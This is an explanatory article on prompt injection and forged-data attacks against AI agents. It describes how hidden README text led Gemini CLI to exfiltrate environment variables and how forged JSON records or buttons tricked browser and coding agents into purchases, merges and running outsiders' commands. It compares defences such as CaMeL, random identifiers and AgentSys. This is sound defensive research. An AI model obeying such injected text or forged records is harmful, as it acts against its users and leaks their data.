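In Tracebit's demonstration, the instructions were in the project's README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. They were deep inside a long standard licence, which the agent would process in full but an experienced engineer would skip. The agent followed them and first asked for permission to run a harmless search, a kind of command that a user was likely to approve for the whole session. The software then treated a second command as already approved because it compared the two too loosely. The second command sent the user's environment variables, which often include passwords, to a remote server, and a flaw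 in the display hid the command from the user.

Google first rated the report S4 for severity, then raised it to the more serious S1 and released a fix on 25 July. In the fixed version, the user sees the whole command and has to approve each additional program it runs. Tracebit found no such vulnerability in OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's coding agent. Both checked commands more carefully, and their models also seemed more resistant to the injected text. The attack depended on two ordinary software faults as well as on the model obeying the injected text, and repairing the faults was enough to stop it.

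By default, Gemini CLI also ran outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and servers a program can reach. Google pointed out that a red warning stayed on screen the whole time.

### Why code is a special case

A coding agent often has to follow instructions it finds in files, whereas the hotel agent never needs to obey a review. A README may explain how to install the project, and Gemini CLI reads special files in which developers leave directions for the agent. A rule against following any text in a repository would prevent the attack but also much of the agent's normal work. Gupta and Tembey cite a benchmark, AgentDyn, in which defences that had looked effective on fixed tests blocked helpful instructions from outside sources.

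Code also lets an attacker cause harm without persuading the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a project's tests, and one test file deletes the user's documents. The agent understands its task and obeys only the user, but executing the file still does the harm. Better separation of instructions from data wouldn't help, because the task is to run the data. A sandbox limits the damage whether or not the attack depends on persuading the model.

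Some office tasks have the same structure. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file, so the agent has to take the amount and recipient from that file. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. Limiting GPT-4o to the tools its task required cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but this can't protect the cases where the attack needs no other tools.

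### Page text, buttons and images

TRAP tested whether the form of a web page changes how susceptible an agent is to attack. Its agents worked on copies of six popular websites, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a link or button that led to the attacker's site. When agents observed pages as accessibility trees, the average success rate of attacks across six models was 25%, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

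In a separate test on the calendar site, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with the tree and a screenshot. The difference isn't significant, but the test was small, and the results are compatible with a screenshot changing the rate by anywhere from a 6-point decrease to a 10-point increase. The tree contained the injected text in both conditions, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent receives only a screenshot.

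The kind of page element mattered much more. With the same email task and 35 matched injections, a button worked far better than a hyperlink:

| Model | Button | Hyperlink |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46% | 6% |

Agents may be more likely to see a button as a necessary part of the page and a link as optional reading. Location also mattered. On the copy of LinkedIn, injections rarely worked in random posts but often worked in a profile's "About" section, where agents were looking for information about the person. On the calendar site, changing at most a fifth of an injection's words to refer to the user's task raised the number of successes from 7 to 39 in 210 runs. In each case, agents were more likely to obey text that seemed to be part of the task.

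Images can also carry commands. Greshake and colleagues built an example in 2023 with instructions hidden in a picture. Strong models now read printed text in images well, so an agent with a camera could presumably obey instructions on a sign or poster. Marking such text as untrusted is harder than marking a web page. Software can label a whole photograph as outside data, but it must find the words on a sign before it can put delimiters around them.

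### Ranking instructions by source

One of the two main ways developers try to reduce mistaken obedience is to train a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first, then the user's request, then anything in a tool response. Training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. Given the hotel review, such a model should report the parking and the rating and ignore the request about the calendar.

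Another defense is to mark outside text with delimiters and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. This needs no retraining, but it depends on the model following that rule. A related method repeats the user's request after every tool response. In AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 27.8% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 69.0% to 85.5%, probably by keeping it focused on the task. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that repeating the request would stop attackers who plan for it.

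Zverev and colleagues devised a test of how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into the network itself, also uses the test. It has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a piece of data. The tester adds an unrelated request, called a probe, once to the instruction and once to the data. For example, the instruction might be to summarize a hotel review and the probe to name the capital of France. A model that separates instructions from data well answers "Paris" when the probe is in the instruction, and treats the question as part of the review when it is in the data. Requiring both prevents a model from scoring well by ignoring every probe. The probes are harmless and don't try to persuade the model, so a good score doesn't guarantee resistance to a determined attacker.

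*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared marking with a check outside the model. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters handled simulated network faults, using tickets and logs that contained false approvals or direct commands. It tested each defence against 240 attacks.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Outside text marked | 18.3% |
| Second model call that never sees the outside text | 10.0% |
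| Configuration changes always blocked | 5.0% |
| Approval checked in a separate record | 0.0% |

Blocking every configuration change also stopped all the legitimate ones. The separate check let those through because it used ordinary code to look up whether a change had been approved, and for which device and time. This result depends on the attacker being unable to alter the approval record. The check suits actions with a formal approval process, which a coding agent's commands usually lack.

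### Whether training can solve the problem

The best evidence that training can make models more resistant is the difference between models of similar ability. Claude 3 Opus resisted AgentDojo's attacks far better than GPT-4o, though the two were about equally capable. In TRAP, GPT-5 completed more ordinary tasks than DeepSeek-R1 (89% against 67%) and obeyed the injected instructions less than a third as often. Evidently a model can become more resistant without becoming less useful. People also routinely read instructions meant for others without following them, so the skill can be learned.

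The argument that training can't fully solve the problem is that models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. They have to learn the distinction, and what they learn can fail on unfamiliar text. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The adapted attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash also show that even when known attacks rarely succeed, new ones can succeed much more often.

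Even a model that always knew where each sentence came from would still have to decide which instructions to follow. When a user asks an agent to follow a README, the user gives the file some authority, usually without saying how much. That authority probably covers installing a library and doesn't cover sending passwords to a server, but many commands fall somewhere in between. A ranking of sources doesn't settle those cases, so the model has to judge what the user would want.

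Training can therefore make agents less likely to obey strangers' instructions, to the point where it rarely happens, and nothing in these results suggests that training has reached its limit. But it can't yet guarantee that an agent will never obey them. An agent that reads outside text and can also spend money, delete files or send private data still needs safeguards that work even when the model is fooled, such as a sandbox, a narrow set of tools, or an approval that the agent can't grant itself.

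## Forged records inside tool responses

An agent that never follows an outsider's instructions can still act on false data the outsider supplies. In a data injection attack, an outsider writes text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as a sender's name or a button's identifier, and the agent uses it to carry out the user's task. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that such attacks succeeded about half the time against an agent that almost never followed injected instructions. Only one of the defences they tested stopped every attack, and it left the agent unable to complete most of its ordinary tasks.

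### One email or two

Here is an invented email as a tool might return it:

```
{"email_id": "m-207",
 "sender": "bookings@dune-hotel.example",
 "subject": "Your stay",
 "body": "Your room is ready from 15:00."}
```

The mail service assigns the `email_id` and `sender`, and the tool supplies the field names. These are trusted data, assuming the service and the tool work correctly. Whoever wrote the email chose the subject and body, so those values are untrusted.

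If the user tells the agent to act only on emails from the hotel, the decision depends on the `sender` field, which an outsider can't edit. But an outsider can send an email whose body imitates a second email record, with the hotel's address as its sender. Although the mail service has only one email, the model may read two and act on the one that seems to come from the hotel.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from instruction injection in a pair of formulas, simplified here. M is the model's output, I the instructions, T the trusted data and U the untrusted data. The attacker's text, A, always arrives as part of U. In an instruction injection, the model responds roughly as if A were part of its instructions:

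M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

In a data injection, it responds as if A were part of the trusted data:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

A defence that only keeps A out of I does not keep it out of T. Besides forging an email, an outsider can imitate the agent's record of its own tool calls and their results, so that the agent seems to have taken a step it never took.

### Strict parsers and approximate readers

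Databases have had a similar problem for decades. In an SQL injection, an attacker types punctuation into a web form so that the database treats the text after it as a command. One common remedy is escaping, which marks special characters in outside text so that the parser treats them as ordinary characters. JSON, for example, puts a backslash before a quotation mark inside a value. A parser follows fixed rules, so correctly escaped text can't end a field, even if it looks like the start of a new one.

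A language model infers the structure of a record from patterns rather than fixed rules, and an escaped quotation mark looks much like a real one. Choi and colleagues tested forged JSON records that replaced the real delimiters with substitutes, from lookalike punctuation to unrelated symbols. A parser would have treated all of them as plain text, but GPT-5.2 accepted the forged data in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases. Escaping the delimiters, the standard remedy for databases, offered little protection, as the model still accepted the forged data in 41.8% of cases.

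Page outlines were more sensitive to the exact characters. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded every time with the real delimiters and 20.0% to 53.3% of the time with substitutes.

This tolerance is also useful, presumably because it helps models read newly invented table formats and truncated JSON responses. Training a model to reject anything irregular could make it worse at reading both.

For JSON, a forgery's overall structure mattered more than its punctuation. Across six models, complete forged records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fields that didn't form a valid record.

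### Tests on six models

To measure the weakness apart from any particular agent, Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases about tool responses. 112 of them used JSON records of emails, calendar events, cloud files, paper reviews, and GitHub issues and comments. The other 45 used page outlines in the style of Nanobrowser, an open-source browser agent. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model returned the forged data.

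| Model | JSON, correct without attack | JSON, attack success | Outline, correct without attack | Outline, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 41.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.0% | 40.3% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 34.3% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.8% | 31.3% | 97.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 43.3% | 97.8% | 93.3% |

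The JSON attack rates all match fractions with a denominator of 67, which suggests 67 attacks per model. The standard error would then be about 6 points, too large to rank the models on JSON. The outline rates match fractions with a denominator of 15, so they are even less precise. Still, 5 of 15 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 14 of 15 against Gemini 3 Flash, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

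Outlines may be easier to forge than JSON records because each entry is one short line, with fewer fields to imitate. Browser agents also don't escape delimiters in page text, so an attacker can put real delimiters in a page.

### Weaknesses in browser and coding agents

Choi and colleagues then demonstrated data injections against products that people use. In each case, the agent relied on data it had good reason to trust.

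| Trusted data | What the outsider forged | What the agent did | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier of a page element | A button, inside a product review | Clicked a purchase button while summarizing reviews | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| Author of a comment | Advice from a project's maintainer | Ran the outsider's command | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Record of earlier tool calls | The result of looking at a code change | Merged a change it had not examined | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
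| Sender of an email | A message from a third party | Named the wrong sender | ChatGPT, Claude |

The browser agents numbered page elements consecutively, so an outsider could predict a real button's number. When the model chose a number, the agent's software looked it up in a private list and clicked the matching element. The list was correct throughout the attack, but the number the model chose for one button belonged to another.

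Asking the user for approval did little to help. Claude in Chrome's request didn't show which element the agent was about to click. The coding agents showed the command they wanted to run, but their explanation repeated the forgery, for example by attributing the command to the maintainer. A better request would use the software's own records, such as the real button's label from the browser agent's private list or the comment's real author from GitHub.

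An attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data. The format is easy to find when the agent or its tools are open source, and an attacker can often learn it by observing a program that runs on their own computer. Vendors' servers assemble some formats out of sight, but the researchers recovered those too, so keeping a fixed format secret is a weak defence.

### Disclosure and later safeguards

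Choi and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the vendors before publishing in July 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. According to *Agent Data Injection*, an article from the Vietnamese security company FPT IS, the team sent the reports in January, and the lead researcher, Woohyuk Choi, said they had "not been informed of any fix". Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind.

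Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's site, that the browser attack still worked with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS reports that it also worked with another, Claude Sonnet 5. In the Opus demonstration, the model placed the order before it recognized the deception and refused to click any further.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an undated announcement that covers models newer than Opus 4.8, describes stronger safeguards for its browser agent: further training against injections, probes that scan tool results, and a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request. In a set of attacks by professional testers, 3.8% succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without the probes and classifier. With both, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

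These figures may be weak evidence about forged records, because the announcement defines prompt injection as hidden instructions and mentions neither forged data nor random identifiers. The action classifier should still block the click if it receives the real button's label, because a purchase doesn't match a request to summarize reviews. If it receives only an identifier and the model's explanation, it could make the same mistake as the model. The announcement doesn't specify which information the classifier gets, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Google has changed its products in response to the reports.

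### Random identifiers

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the click attack because it gives page elements random identifiers. An attacker who writes a review can't know which identifier the browser will assign to a button when someone later opens the page.

Choi and colleagues extended the idea to JSON by adding a random six-character code to each field name. The `sender` field might become `sender_q4m8zt` in one response and carry a different code in the next. The prompt includes an instruction to trust only fields with the current code. If the code uses lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion (36⁶) possibilities.

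In the six-model test, this cut the success rate of attacks that didn't guess a code to at most 3.0% on JSON and to zero on outlines. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2% to 74.1% on JSON and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 83.9% to 78.6%.

The researchers also tested attacks that used the correct code, as if the attacker had guessed it. On outlines, these attacks succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, so the protection came entirely from the code being unpredictable. On JSON, they succeeded no more than 3.0% of the time, which is surprising because a forged field with the right code should look genuine. The warning in the prompt may therefore have provided much of the protection on JSON, perhaps by making the models more careful about structure in general. A test of the warning without any codes would show how much, but the study doesn't include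 one.

Random codes work when the agent needs the value of a particular field or the identifier of a particular button, but they work less well when it processes a whole list. Suppose an agent adds up the payments in a bank statement, and an outsider has written text that looks like one more payment. The forged entry has no valid code, but the model still counts it because it adds every entry that resembles a payment. The attacks that got past random codes in the tests of whole agents followed this pattern.

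Formats such as Markdown have no field names for software to add a code to, so an agent that reads comments as formatted prose would need some other protection.

### Removing delimiters

Another option is to strip untrusted text of anything that resembles a delimiter. Because models treat many other characters as delimiters, the software has to remove a wide range of them. Choi and colleagues found that this filtering lowered attack success to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on outlines.

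But much legitimate text needs the same characters. A file called `rooms[2].csv` becomes `rooms2.csv`, which may not exist, and a web address stops working without its punctuation. On JSON, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. On outlines, it fell from at least 97.8% to 67.2–80.6%. Escaping the characters would have preserved the text for a parser, but it doesn't reliably stop a model from treating the text as structure.

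### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, uses ordinary software to track where each value came from and decide what the agent may do with it, so it doesn't rely on a model to recognize which data are genuine. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send an arrival time to the contact address in the hotel's latest email.

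1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = latest_email("Dune hotel")
address = ask_reader("Find the contact address", email)
send_email(to=address, text="We arrive at 15:00.")
```

2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never receives the email's text.
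3. A separate reading model extracts the contact address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything even if the email tells it to.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it inherits the email's label as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. In this example, the agent may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the software can block the call or ask the user.

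Steps 1 to 3 follow Willison's 2023 proposal and stop an injected instruction from choosing the agent's actions. They don't stop a data injection, because a forged record can lead the reading model to return the wrong address, which the program then uses. The labels in step 4 close that gap because they depend on which variables the program used, not on how the reading model interpreted the email. Forged punctuation therefore can't turn an untrusted address into a trusted one.

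CaMeL's strict mode also tracks influence that passes through decisions. For example, a program might send a fixed reply only if an email mentions a late arrival. The reply contains no text from the email, but the email's author still controls whether the agent sends it, so strict mode treats that action as untrusted too.

The design has practical drawbacks. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison worries that users who receive too many approval requests will start to accept them without reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a second model adds delay, and estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. They also note that CaMeL trusts the user's request, which an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste in, and that the final answer can repeat an outsider's text.

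### Passing on only the data that is needed

Two later defences also limit what the main model receives from a tool, but without tracking where each value came from.

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model specify in advance the data it needs from a tool call, their format and any limits on their values. For the hotel's contact address, it might specify a single email address. A model then extracts only the specified data from the response, and the agent never receives the rest.

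This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, for example to summarize an email. In that case, the software first gives the text to a model and checks whether the text triggers a tool call. If it does, the software rejects the text or has a model remove the passage that triggered the call. With both steps in place, injected instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time on average across three open models.

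*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool response to a temporary worker agent. Before the call, the main agent declares which fields it needs and their types. The worker reads the raw response and returns those fields as JSON, and the system then discards the worker and everything else it read. If a worker requests an action with outside effects, another model checks the request. That model receives the user's task and a list of tool calls, but not the text the tools returned.

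Discarding the raw responses also prevents an injection from influencing later steps. In tasks with four tool calls, instructions planted in the first response succeeded 60.53% of the time against an undefended agent. The rate was 15.38% for the second response and 5.88% for the third. An early injection stays in the context longer, so the agent has more chances to follow it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% it completed undefended. CaMeL cut the attack success rate to zero, but the agent completed only 29.97% of tasks. AgentSys's isolated workers alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%, but without the checker and the step that cleans suspicious responses, the agent completed only 56.10% of tasks.

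Both studies tested injected instructions, not forged records, which are harder to filter out this way. A forged address fits a field meant for an email address, while an instruction to transfer money doesn't. The check for triggered tool calls would probably miss a forged record too, because the record needn't contain a command. AgentSys accepts any reply that is valid JSON, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the text fields can still contain an attacker's words.

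### The defences compared on whole tasks

Choi and colleagues tested seven types of defence on a modified AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. They changed the tool responses from YAML to JSON, kept 96 ordinary tasks, and added 108 data injections to 935 existing instruction injections.

| Defence | Method | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Classifier screens incoming text | 50.0% |
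| AlignmentCheck | Model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Agent plans before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random identifiers | Field names carry unpredictable codes | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Separate planning and reading models only | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Labels and policies added | 23.1% |
| Progent | Policies restrict tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
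| CaMeL, strict | Labels also follow decisions | 0.0% |

Instruction injections succeeded against the undefended agent in only about two of 935 attempts (0.2%). In 2024, AgentDojo's main attack succeeded against GPT-4o nearly half the time. The attacks and the tool format differ somewhat, but such a large drop suggests that training against injected instructions has worked well, at least for familiar attacks.

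The contrast between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates how much more dangerous data injection is. Developers had years to train models against the instruction injections, while the researchers had just designed the data injections and knew the exact format. Adapted instruction injections, like those used against Gemini 2.5 Flash, might have succeeded more often. The harm from a successful data injection also varies, from a wrong total in an answer to an action the user never wanted.

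The Prompt Guard classifier flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the forged records, because the records contain nothing that resembles a command. AlignmentCheck, the other classifier, looks for actions that don't fit the user's request, but an agent working from forged data still appears to be doing what the user asked. It flagged 14 of the 108 attacks and identified the real cause in one.

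With 108 attacks, the rates between 22.2% and 28.7% are too close to rank. The result for CaMeL's normal mode is misleading because the software the researchers used had a fault. Values lost their untrusted label when the reading model extracted them, so they passed the policy checks. A corrected version might do considerably better.

The undefended agent completed 86.5% of its ordinary tasks. Random identifiers lowered that only to 83.3%, a loss of three tasks in 96, and Progent lowered it to 81.4%. CaMeL's strict mode lowered it to 36.5%. An agent that gives up early will also miss some attacks, but that can't account for the whole improvement. If attacks had failed only in proportion to tasks, about 21% would still have succeeded:

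49.1% × 36.5 / 86.5 ≈ 20.7%

### Whether the cost is inherent

CaMeL's measured utility depends a good deal on how researchers set it up. It kept 47% of the undefended agent's utility in the AgentSys study, and its strict mode kept 42% in this study. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo, but they cite an unrelated paper for that figure. Choi and colleagues also extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer, which may have blocked some harmless replies.

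Some loss is still hard to avoid. For example, a rule against using untrusted values in payments would block AgentDojo's bill-paying task along with the attack. Perfect labels would not help, because honest and fraudulent bills both come from outside. The agent needs further evidence, such as a list of known suppliers or the user's approval.

Tallam and Miller propose making checks stricter as the risk rises. An agent could read low-risk data after a basic check, would ask for a simple confirmation when untrusted data would change the user's own files, and would keep full checks for irreversible or external actions. They don't test this on CaMeL. The proposal should reduce interruptions, but it would let through a forged payment in a bank statement if the user had only asked for the total.

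Preventing forged records should be easier than preventing every harmful use of untrusted data, because the software already has the correct record. For example, a mail service has a record that it delivered one email and who sent it. The ambiguity arises when software writes the record out as text and the model has to reconstruct its structure. If a parser written in ordinary code reads the `sender` field instead, nothing in the email's body can change the result. Tallam and Miller recommend such parsers to save time and money, but the parsers would also improve security.

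The same approach would fix the weakness that random identifiers have with lists. A program that totals a bank statement adds only the payments in the actual data, so a forged payment inside a text field doesn't change the total. Kate and colleagues found that programs were usually better than direct reading at filtering and aggregating long JSON responses, so this approach could make an agent more accurate as well as safer.

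Code can't replace the model when the task requires understanding prose, such as finding the maintainer's advice in a long discussion. But code could give the model one comment at a time and attach the real author to each result. A forged comment would then remain inside the comment its real author posted. The model would need more calls and might miss how the comments relate to each other, and the researchers didn't test this design. Web pages are harder to divide because they mix the site's own text with visitors' text in many layouts. Choi and colleagues expect detailed tracking to reduce utility most on large, unstructured data like this.

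The fall from 86.5% to 36.5% therefore probably overstates the loss from blocking a forged sender or button. It better reflects the loss from a much broader rule, under which an agent may act on almost nothing an outsider has written.
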